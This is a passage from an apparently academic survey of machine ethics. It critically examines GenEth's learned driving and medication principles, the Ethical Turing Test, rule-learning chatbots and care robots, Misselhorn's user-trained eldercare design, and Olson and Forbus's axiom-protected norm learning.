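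The ethicist enters Case 1 and names three relevant features: preventing collisions, staying in lane and autonomy. The positive case is (0, 0, +2), and the program generates the negative case (0, 0, −2). Scores so far run from −1 to +1, so differentials can run from −2 to +2. The program starts with the most general principle, which has lower bounds of (−2, −2, −2) and covers both cases. It then raises the bounds until the principle no longer covers the negative case. Raising the autonomy bound by one step, to −1, is enough. After one case, the principle is that an action is preferable if its autonomy differential is at least −1.

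Case 2 is (0, +2, −2), and its negative is (0, −2, +2). The program goes back to the most general principle and raises the bounds again. A bound of −1 on autonomy excludes the negative of Case 1, and a bound of −1 on staying in lane excludes the negative of Case 2. But the autonomy bound also excludes the positive Case 2, in which autonomy is −2, so the program keeps this clause and adds another with the loosest possible bounds. In the new clause, the autonomy bound has to stay at −2 to include Case 2, and the collision bound can't separate the cases because the collision differential is 0 in all of them. The program therefore raises the lane bound to +1, which excludes the two negative cases, whose lane differentials are 0 and −2. An action is now preferable if its lane and autonomy differentials are both at least −1, or if its lane differential is at least +1.

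Case 3 introduces the last two features, but the principle already gives the right answer, so the program leaves it alone. In Case 4, the ethicist needs wider scales for collisions and harm, from −2 to +2, and the program adds a third clause. After all six cases, an action is preferable if it satisfies any one of five clauses:

1. The lane differential is at least +1.
2. The collision differential is at least +1.
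3. The harm differential is at least +1.
4. The speed differential is at least +1 and the harm differential is at least −1.
5. The lane, autonomy, speed and harm differentials are all at least −1.

In Anderson and Anderson's paraphrase of this principle, staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything an assisted-driving system might face.

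GenEth displays each clause of the principle in plain English and draws a graph linking it to the cases, features and duties behind it. If the car takes over from a speeding driver, its makers can explain why by pointing to the fourth clause and Case 5.

### How far the principle goes beyond the cases

The driver in Case 5 is greatly exceeding the limit, with a speed differential of +4, but the fourth clause requires only +1. The program always looks for the most general principle that excludes the negative cases, and it had been given no case in which a little speeding was tolerable. If the ethicist scored mild speeding as she scored the drive to the hospital, with a differential of 2, the car would have to take control from anyone slightly over the limit without an emergency.

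A rule with fixed weights fits the six cases just as well and leaves the mild speeder in control. With weights of 5 each for collisions, staying in lane and harm, 4 for autonomy and 3 for speed, the right action scores higher in all six cases, by 8, 2, 12, 17, 4 and 2 points. For the mild speeder, taking control gains 6 points on speed but loses 8 on autonomy.

This is a problem for the Andersons' defence of ILP. They say they chose it partly because they had proved in 2006 that linear weights can't capture the relationships between duties. The four medical training cases rule out linear weights on the scale that MedEthEx used, but the driving cases don't. The Andersons also compared their principle with a rule from a decision tree, a method that sorts cases through a series of tests. They preferred their own because it covered more new cases and was easier to read. But covering more new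 cases, such as the mild speeder, is an advantage only if the answers are right.

The second clause has even less support. Case 4 is the only case with a collision differential above 0, but it also involves serious harm to people, and the third clause already covers it. Without the second clause, the other four are still complete and consistent, so the ethicist never said that preventing damage to a vehicle is enough by itself to justify taking over. The clause is a by-product of the way the program searches. None of the six cases sets staying in lane against somebody's safety, either.

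The driving principle also isn't transitive, which is a problem when using it to rank more than two actions. (A relation is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.) Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, which a machine can use to sort actions from best to worst. But suppose the car can also sound a warning, which scores 0 for autonomy, while taking over scores −1 and doing nothing scores +1. The three options are otherwise equal. Under the fifth clause, taking over is preferable to a warning and a warning is preferable to doing nothing, since each choice lowers the autonomy score by only one point. Taking over is not preferable to doing nothing, because it lowers the score by two.

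A year earlier, in the workshop paper, Anderson and Anderson had traced this problem to the bound of −1, which lets an action count as preferable to one that is exactly as good. They suggested treating such ties as negative cases, which would raise the bound to +1 in an example with a single duty. Doing the same for the three options in the car would rank doing nothing best and taking over worst, as expected. The published driving principle still has the loose bounds.

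### How a contradiction produces a new duty

GenEth's most original feature, which the driving example doesn't show, is how it handles contradictions. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores, no rule can fit both, so the program alerts her. She can then change one of her verdicts, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the scale of a feature they share.

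Anderson and Anderson demonstrate this with a machine that reminds patients to take their medication and must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses. In the first case, the patient will be harmed if he doesn't take the medicine on time, so the machine should notify. The user tells the program that not notifying involves harm. The program infers a duty to minimize harm, asks the user to confirm it, and gives the duty a scale from −1 to +1.

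The program then requests a case in which notifying would be wrong. The user enters one in which the medicine would make the patient only a little more comfortable. The right action here forgoes that benefit, so the program infers a duty to minimize benefit. The user rejects this as absurd, and the program switches to a duty to maximize benefit. The right action is then worse than the wrong one on the only duty in the case. GenEth doesn't allow this, because an action can be preferable only if it does better on at least one duty. Widening the scale wouldn't help, so the program asks for another feature. The user adds respect for autonomy and scores it in the first case too.

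In the third case, the medicine would relieve debilitating symptoms, and the machine should notify. The scores are the same as in the case of slight comfort, where notifying was wrong. This time, the user resolves the contradiction by extending the scale for benefit to run from −2 to +2. A large benefit then has a differential of 4 and a small one a differential of 2, and the program can put a bound between them:

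- notify if the harm differential is at least +1, or
- notify if the benefit differential is at least +3, or
- notify if the harm differential is at least −1, the benefit differential at least −3 and the autonomy differential at least −1.

(The same clauses also decide when not notifying is preferable, with the differentials reversed.)

Anderson and Anderson report that this principle gives the same answers as one they had learned earlier with the duties supplied in advance, and they take this as a first validation of GenEth. It is a fairly easy test, since the user introduced exactly the three duties that the earlier program started with.

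In the fourth case, a patient who would get only a small benefit from his medicine doesn't respond to the reminder at all, and the machine should notify. This contradicts the case of slight comfort, in which the patient refused in words. The user decides that the difference is the lack of interaction, so the program adds a duty to maximize interaction, with a clause under which an interaction differential of at least +1 is enough to notify.

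GenEth is closer to Rawls's reflective equilibrium than MedEthEx was. The ethicist revisits earlier judgements, sometimes rescores them, and may change her mind. The program also helps her choose cases by asking for ones that have the opposite answer, contradict earlier cases, or involve duties not yet in the principle.

But the program can't tell the ethicist which way of resolving a contradiction is right. If she has made a mistake, she can almost always keep her verdict by adding a feature that separates the two cases. This can easily go wrong with the duty to maximize interaction. A patient's silence presumably matters because he may be ill, but the learned clause mentions only the silence. If the user scores every unanswered reminder the same, the machine will report a patient who is ignoring it to watch a football match.

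### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that we judge whether a machine can think by seeing if an interrogator can tell its conversation from a person's. The Andersons' version compares choices instead of conversation. An ethicist and the machine each choose an action in the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of their answers match.

Anderson and Anderson gave 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. The questions came from four domains for which GenEth had produced a principle: medication reminders, search and rescue, assisted driving, and the refused-treatment dilemma from MedEthEx. Seventeen of the questions, about 60%, were training cases. The driving questions, for instance, were the six cases above and two new ones. In one new case, a driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit, and in the other, a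 driver brakes for a hay bale with nobody behind.

The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%. The project's own ethicist agreed every time, as she was bound to, at least on the training cases. The other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions, so they agreed in 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%. That is well above the 50% that guessing would produce if each question offered two actions.

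Anderson and Anderson put more stress on the majority, which sided with the program on every question. All five ethicists did so on 17 questions. The other 11 drew 17 disagreements, with no more than two on any question, so two ethicists must have disagreed with the program on six questions and one on five. The project's ethicist never disagreed, so the four outside ethicists must have split evenly on those six, and her vote made the majority. If an even split among outsiders counts as genuine disagreement, then by the Andersons' own standard about a fifth of these dilemmas shouldn't be left to a machine, but four people are too few to settle that.

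Agreement was weakest in the domain of patients refusing treatment. The Andersons had chosen medicine for MedEthEx partly because they expected ethicists to agree about it. They now say that machines are less likely to be used in this domain anyway, because it is so ethically sensitive, and that the clearer agreement in the other three domains is encouraging.

Mixing training and held-out cases makes the result harder to interpret. When an outside ethicist agrees with the program on a training case, they are agreeing with the people who supplied the verdict. That agreement matters because the project depends on it, but only the 11 held-out questions test how well the program generalized. The outside ethicists gave 44 answers to those questions. They disagreed with the program 17 times across all the questions, so their rate of agreement on the held-out ones could be anywhere from 61% to 100%.

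A high score on new cases would show that the principle predicts what ethicists say about dilemmas like the ones in the test. It wouldn't show that the ethicists are right, or that the principle captures their reasons for choosing an action. The score also depends on who writes the questions. Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise agreement by rewording questions to make the relevant ethical features clearer. This would help if the ethicists had misread a question. But an ethicist may also disagree because she thinks something else is relevant, and pointing her toward the program's features would make that harder to discover.

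Few other projects have evaluated their systems better. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), who also discuss the Andersons' test in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, observe that most work on building ethical machines comes with no evaluation or only an informal one, often a few example scenarios.

### Learning a chatbot's rules from its trainer

The Italian computer scientists Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi proposed a different use of ILP, to fill in the details of a code of conduct, in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019). A company's code may tell its customer-service staff to be honest, but not whether a particular sales pitch is dishonest. Their chatbot would learn rules linking the code's general duties to particular cases from examples. It starts with a few rules, such as that giving customers incorrect information is unethical. A trainer types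 in requests and replies and labels each reply as unethical or not. The sentences are translated into logical facts, and an ILP program called ILED revises the rules after each new exchange.

The first four exchanges in their example go as follows.

| Chatbot's reply | Trainer's label | Rule after this exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence | Unethical | Every reply is unethical |
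| Makes a claim about another product, with supporting evidence | Not unethical | A reply is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence |
| Tells the customer that she will get fat without the product, which exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
| Exploits the customer's emotions but spreads no false belief | Not unethical | A reply is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief |

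This program checks whether a single reply breaks a rule, whereas GenEth compares two actions and weighs duties by degree. Each property of the reply is either present or absent. The designers fixed in advance the properties that could appear in a rule, and the example has only three: a lack of evidence, a false belief and exploited emotions.

The fourth label conflicts with one of the lessons Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach the chatbot, that it is wrong to manipulate customers by deliberately making them afraid or sad. Once the trainer has accepted a reply that exploits the customer's emotions, no consistent rule can condemn a reply only because it does so. To recover the intended lesson, the designers would need another property, perhaps one that separates harmless appeals to emotion from manipulative ones. GenEth might have prompted the trainer for such a property if she had also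 condemned a reply with the same properties as the accepted one, whereas with ILED someone has to add it to the list.

The experiment was preliminary and used few examples, and the group left testing in real chats for future work. Their case for the method rests mainly on its design. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue that ILP suits ethics because it can learn from few examples and produces rules that people can inspect and correct. They cite an experiment in which people who couldn't work out a concept from the data could apply it correctly once they were given the definition an ILP system had learned. They also think ethicists should either write a machine's ethical rules or approve the ones it learns. The chatbot's trainer doesn't have to be an ethicist, so approval by one would be an extra step.

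The group later moved the method from chatbots to care homes. Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, imagine a robot called Hal. A resident, Carla, asks it to fetch her some insulin that belongs to another resident, Dave. Hal consults its human teacher, who asks whether Dave is diabetic. From six labelled examples, the program learns that it is unethical to take someone's insulin unless Hal knows that the person isn't diabetic.

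This is a sensible default, since Hal leaves the insulin alone when he doesn't know. The group's logic is well suited to such rules, which depend on what the machine has no evidence for. But the only relevant fact the rule could mention was whether the owner is diabetic, so it left out whether Dave agrees, how much insulin he has to spare, and whether Carla will die without it. Dyoub and colleagues say that a lack of training examples is one of their main difficulties. A longer list of facts would have helped at least as much here, because more examples described in the same terms would have led to much the same rule.

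The group's recent work relies less on learning. Dyoub and Lisi describe a system that estimates the ethical risk in a situation and chooses an action to match. It uses fuzzy rules, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to a degree. Human experts write these rules by hand in the current version, although the system could in principle learn them from data. The new element is a formal check of the whole rule set for gaps, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy. GenEth's principles could benefit from a similar check, since the driving principle contains a redundant clause and can rank each of two actions above the other. In *Towards practical ethics for AI*, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026) return to deriving ethical rules from experience and propose a modular framework for doing so, which they illustrate with medical case studies.

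*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents a newer form of ILP, in which a neural network takes positive and negative examples from a new domain and produces a rule without further training. As in GenEth, the goal is a complete and consistent rule made up of alternative clauses. If someone used such a network for ethics, an ethicist could read the rule as easily as the Andersons' five clauses, but she would have more trouble finding out why the network produced that rule rather than another that fits the same cases. In GenEth, she can work through the bounds by hand and see that the car stops mild speeders because nobody entered a case about them.

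## Care robots: learning from ethicists' cases or from the user's choices

GenEth's principles compare two actions that an ethicist has already scored. A robot in a care home has to score the actions itself, and rescore them whenever a patient stops moving or its battery runs low. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson spent about ten years moving from a medication reminder to a robot that can do this, with ethicists as its teachers throughout. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn proposes that the person receiving care should teach the robot instead.

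### From a reminder to a robot

The Andersons' first eldercare system, EthEl (2008), reminds patients to take their medication and decides when to tell relatives or a medical service that they haven't taken it. According to *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024), a doctor or nurse enters the time of each dose, its greatest benefit, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it and how long that harm would take to develop. As the hours pass, EthEl recalculates how much each option satisfies or violates the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy. It then applies the rule that MedEthEx learned from its four cases.

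Suppose the harm from missing a painkiller takes four hours to develop fully. Soon after the patient refuses it, very little harm has occurred, so EthEl can leave the patient alone. By the third hour, the harm may justify another reminder or a call to the nurse. A simpler device might call the doctor after every third refusal, whatever the drug.

However, these inputs all concern the drug. MedEthEx's rule depends mainly on whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and EthEl could not determine this from the inputs Misselhorn lists.

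In 2010 the Andersons put the procedure into a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall that can move around, recognize faces, grasp objects and handle simple speech. It could find a patient, bring her medication, remind her to take it and notify a doctor or nurse if necessary. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, the Andersons say they believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

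The general method is called case-supported, principle-based behaviour. The designers list every robot action that could matter ethically. The robot scores each action on each duty, ranks the actions by a principle learned from cases, and carries out the highest-ranked one. When circumstances change, it ranks the actions again.

The robot therefore uses the principle to choose among all its possible actions, not only to rule out unacceptable ones. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) complain that designers usually block unacceptable behaviours in an ad hoc way, which often restricts a robot more than necessary. They count even staying awake as an ethical choice, because it uses energy and shortens the machine's life. In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson adds that such a robot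 never has to recognize a situation as an ethical one, because it applies the same principle to every choice, however trivial.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with an imagined day in an assisted-living home. A robot leaves its charger once its battery is full enough and goes round offering the residents help. It stops to find a nurse for a resident in distress. Another resident, busy talking, puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this. Later, he would soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, so when he ignores a second reminder, the robot tells a nurse. It then returns to its charger because its battery is low.

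### How the value-driven robot chooses

The Andersons built a working version of this idea with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running it on a simulated robot and a real one. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how it works.

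The robot can take six actions: charge its battery, remind a patient to take her medication, engage her if she has been still for too long, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task. It has seven duties: honour commitments, stay ready for work, prevent harm to the patient, do her good, keep her interacting, respect her autonomy, and stop her from remaining immobile.

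Staying ready is the robot's duty to maintain itself. The robot has this duty because it can't carry out its other duties with a flat battery. Michael Anderson explains in *Towards Moral Machines* that the duty doesn't give the robot any moral standing.

To make a decision, the robot first turns its sensor readings and instructions into ten yes-or-no facts, which Liao and colleagues call perceptions. Two are about the battery (low, fully charged) and three about the medication (reminder due, patient reminded, patient refused). The other five are whether the patient has been immobile for too long, whether the robot has engaged her, whether she fails to interact, whether the robot has warned her, and whether she has ignored the warning. A decision tree uses these perceptions to score every action on every duty from −2 to +2. The robot then sorts the actions, using the learned principle to compare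 them in pairs. It can repeat the whole process about ten times a second.

In one set of scores shown by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding the patient gets +1 for honouring commitments, while every other action gets −1. The robot reminds her. Now suppose that the battery is full and the patient refuses her medication. Liao and colleagues give the scores below for this situation, listed here from the best action to the worst. (All the scores for interaction and immobility are 0.)

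| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The principle has ten clauses, each with a lower bound for every one of the seven duty differentials. Warning and notifying differ only in autonomy, where warning is better by 1. The fifth clause ranks warning higher because it prefers an action that is at most one degree worse for readiness and no worse for any other duty.

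Compared with seeking a task, warning the patient is two degrees better for preventing harm and one better for readiness, but two worse for doing good and one worse for autonomy. Under the seventh clause, an action wins if it is at least one degree better at preventing harm, no worse for immobility, at most one degree worse for commitments and at most two degrees worse for doing good. The warning meets these conditions, and the clause sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, so the robot warns the patient.

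The ninth clause governs most conflicts between the robot's need to charge and its work. It lets the robot charge instead of doing some good for the patient, but only if charging is at least three degrees better for readiness and no worse for anything except doing good. In the table, charging is two degrees better for readiness than seeking a task, so charging ranks lower.

A due reminder usually takes priority over charging as well. But if the battery were so low that charging was 4 points better for readiness, the most the scale allows, the principle wouldn't rank either action above the other, and the robot might charge while a patient misses her heart tablet. In *Towards Moral Machines*, Michael Anderson advises choosing either action when time runs out, but his advice is for closely tied duties, and this isn't a close tie.

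### What the robot learned and what people set by hand

The project's ethicist developed the duties with GenEth, and the lower bounds in the ten clauses came from cases. The designers chose the six actions and ten perceptions, and someone had to decide how many minutes of stillness were too long.

The decision tree falls somewhere between the two. A program built it from examples, so in a technical sense the robot learned it too. But in these examples, the project ethicist scored how far each action would satisfy or violate each duty in a given situation, rather than judging which action was right. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow up to 1,024 situations, though some are impossible, and each situation needs 42 scores.

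The order in which the robot reminds, warns and notifies depends on these scores, which the ethicist assigns, at least as much as on the principle. If warning and notifying would prevent the same harm and differ only in autonomy, the principle always ranks warning higher. The robot can therefore move on to notifying a nurse only if the tree changes the scores after the patient ignores a warning. It stops reminding a patient who has refused because a reminder's score for honouring commitments drops from +1 to −1.

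The perceptions also don't record what the medication is for, so a refused vitamin pill and a refused heart tablet lead to the same ten answers and the same scores. EthEl could distinguish these cases ten years earlier because a doctor had entered the greatest harm that could result from missing the medication.

The robot also cannot perceive whether the patient understands what she is refusing, so under the seventh clause it will warn a clear-headed patient whenever her refusal scores as slightly harmful. MedEthEx would have told a health worker to accept such a refusal even if the patient was likely to die. The robot's rule is still defensible, because the nurse it eventually notifies can find out whether the patient understands. But it differs from the rule that the Andersons' earlier cases supported, and a patient who has made up her mind may find the warnings unpleasant.

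The first clause is harder to defend. It ranks an action higher if it is at least two degrees better at preventing immobility, again with limits only on commitments and doing good. Taken literally, the clause puts getting a motionless patient to move above preventing severe harm to her. That makes sense if she has collapsed, but not if she is dozing in a chair and overdue for her heart tablet. Presumably no training case required choosing between preventing immobility and preventing serious harm.

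Liao and colleagues point out that the robot could not explain its decisions, so they translate its reasoning into a formal argument. Every action that satisfies at least one duty starts with an argument in its favour. If another action beats it under some clause, that counts as an attack on the argument. After the refusal, only the argument for warning survives. If the patient's daughter asks why the robot didn't notify the nurse immediately, staff can tell her that a warning prevented as much harm and intruded less. The same technique can detect contradictory perceptions, such as a battery that registers as both low and fully charged. But the argument takes the scores as assumptions, so staff can't use it to explain to the daughter why notifying counts as −2 for autonomy.

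Tests on a simulated and a physical robot show that the procedure works well enough to control a machine, but they are weaker evidence that its choices are ethical. The ethicists who took the Andersons' 2014 Ethical Turing Test answered questions about medication reminders, not about choices among these six actions. Manufacturers had not adopted the idea by 2022, when Ramanayake and Nallur's *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* found no evidence of ethical reasoning in commercial eldercare robots.

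### Asking the person who receives the care

Misselhorn's design starts from the capability approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. On this view, people are entitled to the capabilities they need to live well, including bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of their minds and senses, and the ability to form their own idea of a good life. These capabilities are the fixed part of the robot's ethics, but how much each one counts depends on the user.

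The design has four steps:

1. Researchers interview people who need care about which values matter to them, and use the capability approach to organize the answers into a list. Ethicists join focus groups to discuss answers that seem distorted.
2. The researchers write scenarios from daily care in which these values conflict. For example, how often should the robot disturb someone who isn't moving? Should it monitor her health constantly and report to a hospital?
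3. Programmers translate the values and scenarios into algorithms.
4. The robot presents the scenarios to its user at home. From her choices, it builds a profile of the values she holds and how she ranks them.

After this training, the robot keeps adjusting the profile as the user tells it whether its decisions were right. If the user cares a lot about autonomy and little about health risks, the robot interferes less. It also checks that it is working properly and switches itself off if there is a serious safety problem. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn adds that the user must be able to override any decision. She calls the result a moral avatar, an extension of the user's moral character.

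Nobody had built such a system when Misselhorn published the design in 2019, and her 2024 article still presents it as a proposal, so there are no results to compare with the Andersons'. She calls her approach hybrid and theirs top-down, but in both the robot learns from examples within a framework of values. The bigger difference is that the Andersons' robot learns from ethicists' cases, while hers would learn from the user's choices.

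Misselhorn doesn't specify how the robot would turn choices into weights. Suppose it uses fixed weights, the simpler design that the Andersons rejected for MedEthEx. The user says the robot should not disturb her after half an hour of stillness. In this example's invented numbers, disturbing her would add 1 for health and subtract 1 for autonomy. She also says it should call a neighbour if she falls, even if she would rather manage alone. Calling would add 3 for health and subtract 1 for autonomy. Her weight for autonomy must then be between one and three times her weight for health.

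On a hot day, she turns down a glass of water. Pressing her to drink would raise health by 2 and lower autonomy by 1. The robot should press her if autonomy has 1.5 times the weight of health, but not if it has 2.5 times the weight. Her two answers fit both weights, so the robot can't tell from them what to do. The toy robot had the same problem with its three cases about refused tablets, but this robot can easily solve it by asking her.

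### Who should judge the cases

The Andersons rely on ethical experts, but Misselhorn doubts that anyone has the authority this requires, because ethicists agree much less than experts in other fields do and everybody has to deal with moral situations in daily life. Following Rawls, she holds that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about ethics because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague, and people with different experiences weigh the same considerations differently. She concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, especially when these mainly affect themselves. Experts would be paternalistic if they decided what matters in a stranger's care without involving that person.

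She also asks whether one ethicist is enough to teach such a machine. The question is fair for the value-driven robot, because the project's ethicist provided the examples for the decision tree, although the Andersons' method calls for a consensus of ethicists.

She also objects that the three medical duties are too few. They don't separate physical health from mental well-being, and she doubts that they cover dignity, privacy, bodily integrity, enjoyment or play. The value-driven robot has seven duties, but privacy and dignity aren't among them, and two of the added duties are about the robot doing its job. An ethicist could add privacy by entering a case about it into GenEth, but the robot would then need to perceive when privacy was at stake, which is harder. In one of Ramanayake and Nallur's test scenarios, a monitoring robot follows a patient to the bedroom of a bedridden neighbour who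 may not want a camera there. The value-driven robot couldn't identify whose room it was entering from any of its ten perceptions.

Misselhorn's third objection is that a learned rule treats everyone alike. A patient who is afraid of falling may like a robot to check on her whenever she sits still, while another may find this infuriating. The first clause of the robot's rule applies to both patients in the same way, since it allows any loss of autonomy. A carer could lengthen the time before stillness counts as a problem, but only if she knew the setting existed.

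She thinks the Andersons can't solve this problem within their method, because they leave moral judgements to ethicists. That seems too strong, since an ethicist could enter one case for each patient, with the same amount of stillness but opposite verdicts, and resolve the contradiction in GenEth by adding the patient's own wishes as a feature. The robot would still need a way to learn those wishes, and could use something like Misselhorn's scenarios.

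The Andersons have moved only slightly toward Misselhorn's position. In *Towards Moral Machines*, Susan Anderson maintains that applied ethicists who know the relevant field have expertise that others lack and should be involved in learning the principles. She also objects to modelling machines on human behaviour, because people are prone to behave badly: "We are not ideal beings!" She now accepts some role for public opinion in the case of driverless cars. Misselhorn replies that adding a majority view to the experts' opinion would leave care just as paternalistic.

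Susan Anderson's point about behaviour is a good reason not to train a robot on recordings of what carers do. It applies less to Misselhorn's robot, which asks a person how she wants to be looked after, because a woman who accepts more risk for more privacy hasn't behaved badly.

The point about expertise is partly right, since an ethicist may be better than the user at noticing that two of her answers conflict, or that she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. But an ethicist probably has no special knowledge of how much privacy this woman should give up. The ethicists behind MedEthEx seem to have accepted something similar, since they agreed that a fully autonomous patient may refuse treatment whatever the ethicist would have chosen. Ethicists could agree on which decisions belong to the user and let her set the weights in those decisions.

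In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues propose guiding a robot with cases from several ethical frameworks, since people don't agree on which one is correct. This avoids choosing a single framework, but somebody still has to choose the cases.

### When the user is the teacher

People may learn to want little because they have had little, and Nussbaum calls such wishes adaptive preferences. Misselhorn recognizes that they are a danger in care. Some old people think they don't deserve certain treatments, or even that they have no right to go on living because they are no longer useful. A robot that learned its priorities from such a person might stop calling the doctor for her.

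Misselhorn proposes discussing these problems with people in interviews and focus groups rather than letting experts overrule them. The list of capabilities also keeps health among the robot's values, whatever people say they deserve. But the discussions take place while researchers are drawing up the list. When a user answers the scenarios at home in the fourth step, probably through a text interface, nobody asks her why she thinks a doctor's visit would be wasted on her. The list can ensure that her profile includes health, but her answers could still give it little weight. A designer could set a minimum, so that the robot always called for help after a serious fall. This would overrule some users for their own good, which Misselhorn objected to in the Andersons' work, but on a much smaller scale.

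Being able to override the robot doesn't remove this risk. Misselhorn argues that a moral avatar doesn't reduce its user's autonomy, because it decides only when she can't decide for herself, but she can't correct it then either. If she is unconscious on the floor, the robot can rely only on her earlier answers, which she may have given on a good day. Misselhorn notes that people's answers might also depend on whether a scenario describes themselves or somebody else, and leaves this question to experiments.

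Misselhorn intends the robot only for people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. Some of them will develop dementia while they own it. The robot would keep adjusting a user's profile after each correction, and the design includes no test for when it should stop. Freezing the profile would protect her earlier values, but the robot would then ignore anything new she came to enjoy or fear.

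Some philosophers of care would object to using robots to stay independent. They think dependence and vulnerability are part of any care relationship, and that people who use robots for this purpose have misunderstood what matters. Misselhorn finds this view patronizing toward people who want to make their own decisions, though she says nobody should have to use a care robot and the robot must not leave people isolated.

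Misselhorn's design leaves out relatives and carers because she thinks the person receiving care should decide how she is cared for in her own home. For the same reason, Misselhorn doesn't propose it for care homes or self-driving cars, where one person's values would affect many others. Ramanayake and Nallur show how quickly one person's choices can affect others in a care home. When a remote caller steers a video robot into a common room, some residents may not want to appear on camera. A home that uses the robot for doctors' calls may put the caller first, while one that uses it for family calls may put the residents' privacy first. They suggest that each home test a robot on such scenarios before buying it, to check whether its choices fit the home's principles.

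Some conflicts can be resolved with less agreement about weights than they seem to require. In another of Ramanayake and Nallur's scenarios, a patient tells a monitoring robot not to follow her into the bathroom. The robot could obey and wait outside for as long as she normally takes, plus a margin. If she still hasn't come out, it could go in to check on her and call a carer if she needs one.

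## Learning by correction within fixed limits: axioms, precedents and reasons

Misselhorn's care robot would keep adjusting to its user for as long as she owned it. A machine that keeps learning can improve after its designers have run out of training cases, but people can also teach it badly. A boy might tell a household robot that hitting his sister is fine, and his parents might give it conflicting instructions about her bedtime. Some researchers would fix a few moral axioms that no one can teach the machine to abandon. Others would require each new decision to fit the earlier ones, or would let a judge correct the machine's reasons and use those reasons to block its actions.

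### Learning norms from what people say

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, describe a program that learns norms from testimony, meaning people's statements about what one should or shouldn't do. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes how an earlier version translates each sentence into logic and checks whether it already has a norm about the same behaviour in the same context. If it does, it stores the sentence as evidence about that norm. Otherwise it creates a new norm. Each norm classes a behaviour in a context as obligatory, optional or impermissible. For example, smoking in a house might be impermissible.

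The program weighs testimony using Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalization of probability that can leave some of the evidence uncommitted. For each possible answer, it calculates belief, the share of the evidence that supports the answer, and plausibility, the share that doesn't rule it out. The program accepts an answer when the average of the two is at least 0.9.

Suppose each statement assigns 0.9 of its weight to an answer and leaves 0.1 uncommitted (the figures are invented). When one person says that smoking indoors is impermissible, the belief is 0.9 and the plausibility is 1, so the program accepts the norm. A second person then says that smoking indoors is obligatory. The program multiplies the weights of the two statements, discards the contradictory part (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and rescales the rest. "Impermissible" and "obligatory" each have 0.09 of the remaining 0.19, or a belief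 of 0.47, so the program accepts neither. If a third person agrees with the second, the average of belief and plausibility for "obligatory" rises to 0.91, and the program accepts the norm that people must smoke indoors.

A weaker statement, such as that smoking indoors isn't obligatory, wouldn't contradict the first person. Olson and Forbus say it would lower the belief that smoking is impermissible, but with these figures the belief would stay at 0.9.

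### Five axioms

If the program learns from testimony alone, two bad teachers can outvote a good one on any question, including whether murder is wrong. Olson and Forbus therefore gave it five moral axioms that no testimony can change. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, hindering access to resources, and being unfair. The fifth is an obligation to help.

The axioms are very general, so the program uses facts from a large knowledge base called NextKB to connect them to particular acts. If a user asks about kicking a dog, the program constructs an example in which someone kicks a dog and tries to prove that someone in it harms an agent. NextKB contains the facts that dogs are agents and that kicking an agent is a way of harming it, so the proof succeeds. The program then applies the rule that if a behaviour is impermissible in some context, every more specific behaviour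 is impermissible in every more specific context, and concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible.

Olson and Forbus treat whatever follows from the axioms as knowledge and whatever rests on testimony as belief. The program adopts a belief only when it has no knowledge about the matter. It doesn't need a list of conventions, because if it can't connect a behaviour to any axiom, it treats the norm as a convention and accepts what people tell it. The distinction between morality and convention comes from developmental psychologists such as Elliot Turiel, who held that morality concerns things like harm, justice and rights, while conventions are arbitrary and depend on what a society has agreed.

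### A world of misleading teachers

Psychologists test whether children make this distinction by asking them whether an act would be all right if an authority said it was. Olson had already proposed giving machines the same test, because it shows what a system would conclude if its data had been different.

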